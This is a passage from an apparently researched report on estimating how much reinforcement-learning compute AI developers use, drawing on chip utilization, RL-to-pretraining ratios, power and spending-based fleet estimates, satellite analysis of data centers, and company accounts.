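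Newer systems waste less time. Khatri and colleagues tested one called PipelineRL, in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the weights. The generating chips switch to the new weights as soon as these are ready, even in the middle of an attempt. The model reached about the same final performance as under the older arrangement but used less compute, because fewer chips sat idle. Agent training may lower utilization, since a model that runs software has to wait for the results.

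The two ranges that Denain and Wu assume for RL utilization, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, are far enough apart to matter. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10% and 3.2%, a threefold difference. For an RL run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s at $2 per hour, the effect on the cost is:

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (top of the range in the text) | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
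| 10% (middle of the range in the text) | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| 3.2% (middle of the range in the appendix) | 8.9 million | $18 million |
| 1% (bottom of the range in the appendix) | 28 million | $56 million |

The same choice has the opposite effect on an estimate that starts from chip-hours, where the appendix's range gives a third as many operations as the range in the text. Denain and Wu describe their simulation in the appendix, so they probably used its lower range for their published results. R1-Zero also fits the lower range better, but it is one run from around the start of 2025, and current systems may do better.

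Estimates of RL compute based on GPU-hours depend heavily on the assumed utilization. Nvidia disclosed that RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, which gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At R1-Zero's utilization of 2% to 5%, the estimate would be 1.0 to 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

This affects a forecast that Epoch AI made in 2025. It argued that RL was probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because two models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already used more than 10^23 FLOP for RL. The revised figure for R1 is about 10^22 FLOP, and the figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra may be similar. Epoch AI's scenario had RL compute growing tenfold every three to five months, so if it started ten times lower, it would catch up three to five months later.

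### RL compared with pretraining

Few developers have said how much compute they use for RL, and most of the available ratios are outside estimates. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives figures for Google and Alibaba based on Kourabi and Patel's own industry analysis. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4. The most direct statement comes from the coding company Cursor, in *Introducing Composer 1.5*. For Composer 2.5, the available account is second-hand, from Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*.

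| Model | Date | Compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' statements** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | September 2025 | RL: 3.8% by chip time | Disclosed chip-hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | No ratio; RL 10 times o1's | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL: about 100% | xAI's chart, as Ord reads it |
| Composer 1.5 | Before May 2026 | All post-training: over 100% | Cursor |
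| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | All of Cursor's training: about 570% | Cursor's graphic, as Creeta describes it |
| **Outside estimates** | | | |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | RL: under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from published settings |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | RL: under 1% | Epoch AI, from disclosed chip-hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | RL: 10% to 200% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At its launch | All post-training: under 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
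| Alibaba's Qwen models | January 2026 | All post-training: about 5% | Kourabi and Patel |

OpenAI's statement about o3 gives a growth rate but not the amount of compute it started from. Its chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, against training compute. Epoch AI concludes that the axis shows only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about 10,000 times less compute than o3. Such a score would be very unlikely if the axis showed total training compute. To guess the absolute amount, Epoch AI also used a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In January 2025, he wrote that spending on RL was still small at every company, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He also wrote that companies were moving quickly toward spending hundreds of millions and billions of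 dollars.

The range for GPT-5 is wide because OpenAI has disclosed little. RL compute equal to 10% of pretraining compute would barely change the total, while 200% would mean the final training run used three times as much compute as pretraining alone.

A high ratio of post-training to pretraining can also come from less pretraining. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a model is built with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using older methods. If the $2 million were spent on reasoning methods instead, a model with $20 million of pretraining could match that performance. The ratio would rise from 1% to 10% with no increase in post-training spending.

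As with R1-Zero, the comparison between RL and pretraining compute for Grok 4 depends on the unit. If xAI's chart measures chip time, and RL ran at 5% of peak and pretraining at 33%, RL used only about 15% as many operations as pretraining. If the chart measures operations, RL took several times as much chip time as pretraining at those rates.

Cursor's ratios are high partly because it starts with someone else's model. It says it scaled RL twentyfold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 while keeping the same pretrained model, whose name and size it does not give. Cursor says Composer 2.5 starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Creeta reports that about 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into Cursor's own additional training, which is 5.7 times the remaining 15%. That additional training includes more than RL. For the previous version, Composer 2, Cursor also continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly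 on code.

If Kimi K2.5's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for Kimi K2, then Cursor added around 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train Composer 2.5. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's entire training. A database entry based on Kimi K2.5's parameters and pretraining tokens would omit most of the compute used to train Composer 2.5.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed little RL because their developers first fine-tuned them on reasoning generated by models that other companies had trained with RL. Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, so a strong score does not show that a developer used much RL compute of its own.

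The reinforcement-learning compute of DeepSeek's later models is harder to estimate. Kourabi and Patel report that the company trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, like V3, and made 16 attempts at each task, averaging 30,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the tasks would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute. A hundred passes, or a much larger set of other tasks, would raise that to 10%, so the number of tasks alone is weak evidence of how much compute the training used.

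The estimates vary too much between developers to support a single multiplier. Post-training compute had overtaken pretraining compute at Cursor, and RL compute may have matched it at xAI, while Kourabi and Patel put Alibaba at around 5% in January 2026. They thought Google had increased its share for Gemini 3, but that this share was still small compared with those of other leading developers. Neither Alibaba nor Google has confirmed these analysts' estimates.

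### Can performance reveal RL compute?

Outsiders could estimate undisclosed RL compute from a model's scores only if RL compute had a stable relationship to performance. Khatri and colleagues made the first large public attempt to find such a relationship, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips.

Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems that a program could check. They set aside 1,000 problems and measured the share the model solved, averaging over 16 attempts at each. As training continued, this pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

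R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. It also predicted later training well for a larger model and for a mixture of math and code.

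This is very useful to a developer planning its own run. An outsider would need to turn the formula around:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

An outsider can observe R at best, and the other terms depend on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose a model starts at 0.20, reaches 0.50 and has a B of 2. It has used 1.7 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.61, and 3.9 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.52. The compute estimate therefore more than doubles depending on a technical choice the outsider doesn't know, even with C_mid held fixed.

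Compute estimates get less reliable near the ceiling, where much more compute produces almost no improvement. Khatri and colleagues could measure a ceiling only to within about 0.02, even with repeated runs of their own method. If a model scores 0.60, a ceiling of 0.61 implies that it used 6.3 times C_mid, a ceiling of 0.63 implies 3.7 times, and a ceiling of 0.59 would make the score impossible.

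Model size and the length of training attempts also affect performance. The larger model in the study outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. An outsider who doesn't know a model's size or the length of its training attempts could easily mistake either effect for the effect of more RL.

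### The dispute over RL's returns

Comparing OpenAI's models with one another may avoid some of these problems. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the differences between them come mainly from post-training. OpenAI has also published a few charts of how scores rise with RL.

Ord used those charts in November 2025 to compare giving a reasoning model more RL during training with letting it write more tokens when it answers. For o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the score rises about half as steeply with RL compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

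Ord found the same pattern in a later chart that covers both o1 and o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also compared the finished models and found that o3, with about 10 times o1's RL compute, could match o1's scores using a third as many tokens. His rule of thumb is that 10 times the RL compute improves scores as much as 3 times the tokens.

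The rule can also be used to estimate RL compute from token use. On tests of software repair and graduate-level science, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score. Ord notes that he would expect this if GPT-5 had 10 times o3's RL compute. If o3's RL compute was about 10% of pretraining compute, a figure he uses as an illustration, GPT-5's would be around 100%. However, he thought OpenAI had probably not quite reached that level.

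Ord's main conclusion is that scaling up RL was an efficient use of compute only while RL compute was a tiny fraction of pretraining compute. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining increases total training compute by about a tenth. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one full generation of GPT models would take about a million times as much RL compute, which is out of reach. If he is right, a developer with ten times its rival's RL compute has gained only as much as the rival could gain by having its model generate three times as many tokens.

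In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, and that on tasks a model can already do, extra compute is often better used for answering. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because the slopes come from a few points on charts without absolute values and describe the first models of their kind. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, and better methods and better training problems have probably made RL more efficient since.

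Epoch AI cites a study by Khatri and colleagues as evidence that methods matter. Their best method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Epoch AI acknowledges that these experiments were far smaller than the training runs for o1 or o3.

Ord uses the more relevant models, but they all come from one company, and the RL curves come from one math contest. He also found a version of the o1 chart with relative values on its axis, which partly answers the complaint about missing numbers. Epoch AI's point about efficiency is still persuasive, because there is no reason to expect a slope measured on early models to stay fixed as methods improve. At Ord's slope, a gain of 33 percentage points implies 100 times as much RL compute, but only 10 times as much if the slope has since doubled.

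An example from Epoch AI shows how Ord's rule can mislead when applied to newer models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Ord's rule would imply that GPT-5.2 had 70 to 90 times as much RL compute as o4-mini. But GPT-5.2 may also be a larger model, and OpenAI may have trained it to reason more concisely or on better problems. Any of these could account for part of the reduction in tokens, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

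## Estimating a developer's total compute from power, clusters and spending

Outsiders can infer little about the reinforcement learning (RL) behind a model from its scores, so they also estimate the total compute the developer's chips could supply, then how much of it RL could have used.

The main public source for estimates of a developer's total compute is the AI Chip Users explorer, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI works from power, spending, company filings and data centers it can observe. It gives each uncertain input a range, draws random values from the ranges many times, and reports the median result and the interval that contains 90% of results. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the ranges are guesses.

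The estimates for December 2025 vary a lot in quality:

| Developer | Main evidence | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power it disclosed | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guessed share | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guessed share | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
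| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Known chips at two sites | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 |

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI said its capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this into chips, Epoch AI first has to decide whether the figure measures IT power (the maximum draw of the servers and network equipment) or the draw of the whole facility, including cooling. It gives IT power a 90% chance. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, its fleet would be just over 1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and leans slightly toward a higher true figure. Its median for IT power is 1,950 megawatts, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

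The next step is to work out which chips drew that power. OpenAI mostly rented Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that it kept its older chips and that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. If chips took longer to go from sale to first use, more of OpenAI's 2025 additions would have been older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

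An H100 server draws about 1,275 watts per chip, and other IT equipment adds roughly 14%, for a total of about 1,450 watts per chip. A Blackwell GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but does 2.53 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s.

The mix of chips therefore matters. OpenAI added about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, which would be 0.9 million H100e if every new chip were an H100 and 1.6 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's mix gives a figure between the two and brings OpenAI's whole fleet to 1.74 million H100e.

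### Checking the result against spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's spending reflects the average size of the fleet during that year, but the explorer's estimate is for the last day, when the fleet was much larger. Epoch AI therefore estimates OpenAI's spending rate at the end of the year and divides it by rental prices.

If spending grew smoothly at the rate these totals imply, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, Epoch AI's spending-based estimate of 1.64 million H100e implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Dividing the full-year total by the same price would give only 1.1 million H100e.

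The power and spending estimates of OpenAI's compute differ by 6% for 2025. They rely on mostly separate evidence, so the agreement is reassuring. For 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. The intervals overlap, but OpenAI's apparent growth in 2025 is 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. A follower would close a twofold gap in five and a half months at the faster rate, or in seven at the slower rate. Epoch AI prefers the power-based figures because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method requires more assumptions.

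### Anthropic: a rival's memo and a smaller bill

Epoch AI had no comparable disclosure from Anthropic. Its estimate for Anthropic in 2025 starts from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI gave in a memo to its own investors in April 2026. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo described Anthropic as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve." Because OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number, Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

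Anthropic's chips are also more varied. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt. For the rest, which went to Nvidia and Google chips, it uses 977 H100e per megawatt. The estimate depends less on this split than on the power figure. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Reported spending suggests a much smaller fleet. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which is 42% of OpenAI's spending, but its 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. If the companies' fleets had been proportional to their spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e instead of 1.19 million.

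Faster growth and lower prices could explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. If spending grew smoothly and totaled $6.8 billion in 2025, the annual rate would have reached about $11.5 billion by the end of that year. Spread over 1.19 million H100e, that rate comes to $1.10 per H100e-hour. OpenAI's price would be about $1.60 on the same basis. A 30% discount is believable for a company that relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

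Anthropic's accounts for 2026, which it published when it filed to sell shares, are consistent with this. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives this total for the first half of the year, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. The first quarter's expense was therefore about $3.3 billion, or an annual rate of about $13 billion.

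Evidence from data centers also favors the larger fleet. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. An Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held around 200,000 H100e. Those two sites nearly account for 730,000 H100e before adding the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents.

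Anthropic's growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI had no power figure for 2024, so it used spending to estimate 209,000 H100e for that year. The 5.7-fold growth to 1.19 million therefore comes from comparing estimates made with two different methods. It would mean the price Anthropic paid per H100e-hour fell from $1.95 to $1.10 in a year. Cheaper chips could explain part of that drop, but some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method.

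### Why 2026 spending is harder to convert

The explorer has no estimates yet for the end of 2026, and developers' capacity has probably grown several-fold since its latest estimates. Spending data are more current. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole of 2026, so the gap in spending has narrowed a great deal.

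Spending is harder to convert into a number of chips because rental prices vary widely. From October 2026, Google was due to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that these are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price around $4.50 per H100e-hour, several times what large customers paid in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would rent 4.1 million H100e at $1.10 per H100e-hour but 1.0 million at $4.50, which is less than Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The true figure depends on how much Anthropic rents at each price, which it has not published.

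Forecasts of power are inconclusive because they disagree. In its April memo, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A month later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Contracts describe capacity that may be years away. The Information counted at least 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic had signed for since October 2025, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it had already secured, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic may not use all of it, and either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their deal with 90 days' notice.

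Capital spending is also a poor guide to total compute when a company rents its capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 13 megawatts. Over the same period, Anthropic's leases that were signed but had not yet begun reached about $321 billion.

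### Chips that cloud partners run

When cloud companies run a developer's models, the explorer treats the chips differently for Anthropic and OpenAI because the two developers account for them differently. Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's computing, and until 2026 it recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI therefore includes chips run by cloud companies in Anthropic's total, but thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave them out.

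For Anthropic, these chips are estimated indirectly, from sales through its cloud partners. The partners reportedly received $360 million in revenue share in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they keep 20% to 40% of what customers pay, which suggests total sales of roughly $1 billion. Those sales were 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue, but most of its compute went to research and training, so these chips were only about 10% of its total.

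Microsoft's chips for OpenAI's models might add as much as 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Using the same rule for both companies changes the ratio between them:

| Treatment of partner-run chips | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|
| As published (Anthropic's included, OpenAI's left out) | 1.46 |
| Left out for both | 1.63 |
| Included for both, with 25% added to OpenAI | 1.83 |

OpenAI's lead is larger under either consistent rule. For questions about RL, leaving these chips out makes more sense, because a developer may be unable to take them back from its partner for research.

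### Labs inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind, the fleet is easier to estimate than the lab's share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were up and running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. But some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, and the other half also supports advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

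3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 90% range is 20% to 61% for the cloud share and 40% to 81% for the internal share. Moving either share from the bottom of its range to the top adds about 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of SpaceXAI.

Other evidence narrows this only a little. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of central costs in 2025, mostly for AI research and development. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for R&D. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That would leave only 10% for Gemini's consumer products, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business, which is hard to reconcile with what the finance chief said.

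Meta poses the same problem because it uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses 33% to 80% of the company's chips, but describes this estimate as "vibe-sy."

### Measuring a site from above

Satellite images and permits don't depend on what a developer or its rivals choose to reveal. Large AI data centers produce so much heat that most keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where it is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that this equipment is hard to hide.

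Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts estimate power from an image. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and use specifications for hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get IT power. They then use IT power to estimate the number of chips, much as Epoch AI does for OpenAI.

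One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Based on these fans, the method estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling, close to the roughly 212 megawatts implied by the water flow listed in the building's permit. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can still be large. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

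SpaceXAI is the clearest case because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, and most of the numbers come from company statements. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 had at least 110,000 Blackwells. Together the two sites provided about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI's main uncertainty was whether some of the next 110,000 chips were running before January. Its satellite-based estimate suggests they were not. Rented chips add about 60,000 H100e.

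Few developers are this easy to observe. Epoch AI estimates that its data center records covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with an interval of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its own dataset covered 10% to 20% in early 2025. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

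Two trackers can also disagree about a site they both cover. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch AI ranks Project Rainier's Indiana campus first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders cannot easily find out why the rankings differ, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

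Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to go unnoticed, and developers want more of them. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies are seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while larger projects run late. A 25-megawatt site full of GB200s would provide about 30,000 H100e. At 5% of peak 16-bit throughput, a plausible rate for RL, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, roughly a thousand times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run.

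### Who is using the site, and for what

Even an accurate measurement of a site's compute doesn't identify who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but marks Google DeepMind's use of it as "speculative."

A data center's user can also change while the building stays the same. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. An analyst who kept assigning Colossus 1 to SpaceXAI would have overestimated SpaceXAI's compute and underestimated Anthropic's by the same amount, and satellite images would not have shown the error.

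Ownership records can also mislead, because they may not name the AI developer that uses the buildings or chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of planned IT capacity for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, a project company set up by the data-center developer TeraWulf owns the buildings and leases them to the cloud company Fluidstack. Fluidstack supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent. A separate company owns the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases under the same program.

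A site also doesn't necessarily correspond to one training run. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they share an operator or chip owner and are within about 10 kilometers of each other, even if no network connects them. Pilz and colleagues count each campus separately, but expect that power shortages may push companies to spread a single run over several locations.

If a run stays at one site, the site's size limits the run's compute. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus's peak 16-bit performance in March 2025 at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, it would perform 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But a developer may use far less than the limit. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000.

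### The ceiling on a year's operations

Capacity also limits everything a developer can do in a year. The calculation below is not Epoch AI's. It assumes that OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e ran all year without growing in number, that every chip was busy, and that each averaged 30% of the H100's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second:

1.74 × 10^6 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.30 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP

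This ceiling is nearly 800 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and 33 times its estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's table of notable models has no figure for GPT-5, but if GPT-5's final training run took 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling is 160 times that amount.

Thirty percent is a typical rate for pretraining and is generous for RL and serving, so OpenAI's actual total was probably lower. The result changes with the assumptions:

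| Assumption | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| End-2025 fleet, 30% of 16-bit peak | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Same, using Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet | 1.2 to 2.1 × 10^28 |
| Fleet as it grew during 2025, 30% | 8.4 × 10^27 |
| Fleet as it grew during 2025, 5% | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| End-2025 fleet at full 8-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^29 |

The third row is the best comparison for models that OpenAI trained in 2025. If the fleet grew smoothly from 384,000 H100e, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, roughly half its final size.

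An upper limit on a developer's compute is most useful when the developer has few chips. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Using all of them for a single run for 90 days at 30% utilization would have yielded 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP and left none to serve customers. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that no Anthropic run in early 2025 was much larger than Grok 4's.

OpenAI's total compute sets too high a ceiling to reveal much about how much it used for RL. If GPT-5's pretraining took 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's assumed range for RL of 10% to 200% of pretraining compute gives between 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5% utilization, that would have used 0.7% to 14% of OpenAI's chip time in 2025, so the fleet was big enough for either amount.

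The type of chip doesn't show what it is being used for either. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software for distributing its workloads among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud providers. The same chips might generate answers for customers during the day and RL rollouts at night.

An analyst who knew exactly how much compute went to serving could try to subtract it from the total. If OpenAI used 870,000 H100e for serving at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's central estimate, subtracting that from the ends of the 90% interval would leave between 380,000 and 1.3 million H100e for R&D, of which RL is only one part.

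## How developers divide compute between training, experiments and serving

Company accounts reveal more than chip counts about how a developer divides its compute, because companies have to separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Accounts rarely list spending on reinforcement learning (RL) compute separately, but it cannot exceed total spending on R&D compute.

### Spending in 2024 and 2025

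In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors documents that journalists later saw. They put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, relying on projections for the last quarter. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and total R&D compute spending about $5 billion. A three-year schedule would raise that total to $6 billion.

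For 2025, Epoch AI used a reported total of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's cloud computing and a projection of about $9 billion for R&D, which leaves about $7.3 billion for inference, a roughly even split. Better evidence came in June 2026, when Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on OpenAI's audited accounts. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D and $6.0 billion toward the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers. R&D made up 64% of those payments. They total slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for all cloud providers, so they probably cover some things besides computing, but R&D still probably took somewhat more than half of OpenAI's compute spending.

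Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60:40 split. The inference figure is less reliable than the training figure, because Epoch AI derived it from a gross margin and treated every cost of revenue as compute. The $6.8 billion total is more reliable. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based partly on the share-sale filing, gives $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. That would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is plausible because it falls between $2.0 billion in the third quarter and about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

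Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to publish detailed costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax makes video models as well as language models. Epoch AI took the figures below for both companies from their prospectuses.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
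| OpenAI | 2025 | About $9 billion | About $7.3 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, so it had few paying customers to serve. One developer's split is therefore a poor guide to another's. A developer's split can also change over time, as OpenAI's did by about 20 percentage points in a year.

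### Spending in 2026

Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third, by the company's own estimate, went to serving customers, according to its IPO filing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving therefore cost under $3.0 billion. If everything else was R&D, Anthropic was spending on R&D compute at nearly three times its 2025 rate.

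Over the same six months, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue, so serving cost less than 19% of revenue, compared with 60% in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect different definitions, since the 2025 figure includes all costs of revenue. But annualized revenue was seven times the 2025 level, while annualized serving costs were no more than about 2.2 times. Scaling up the 2025 serving bill in line with revenue would have overestimated serving costs at least threefold and led to the conclusion that little was left for research.

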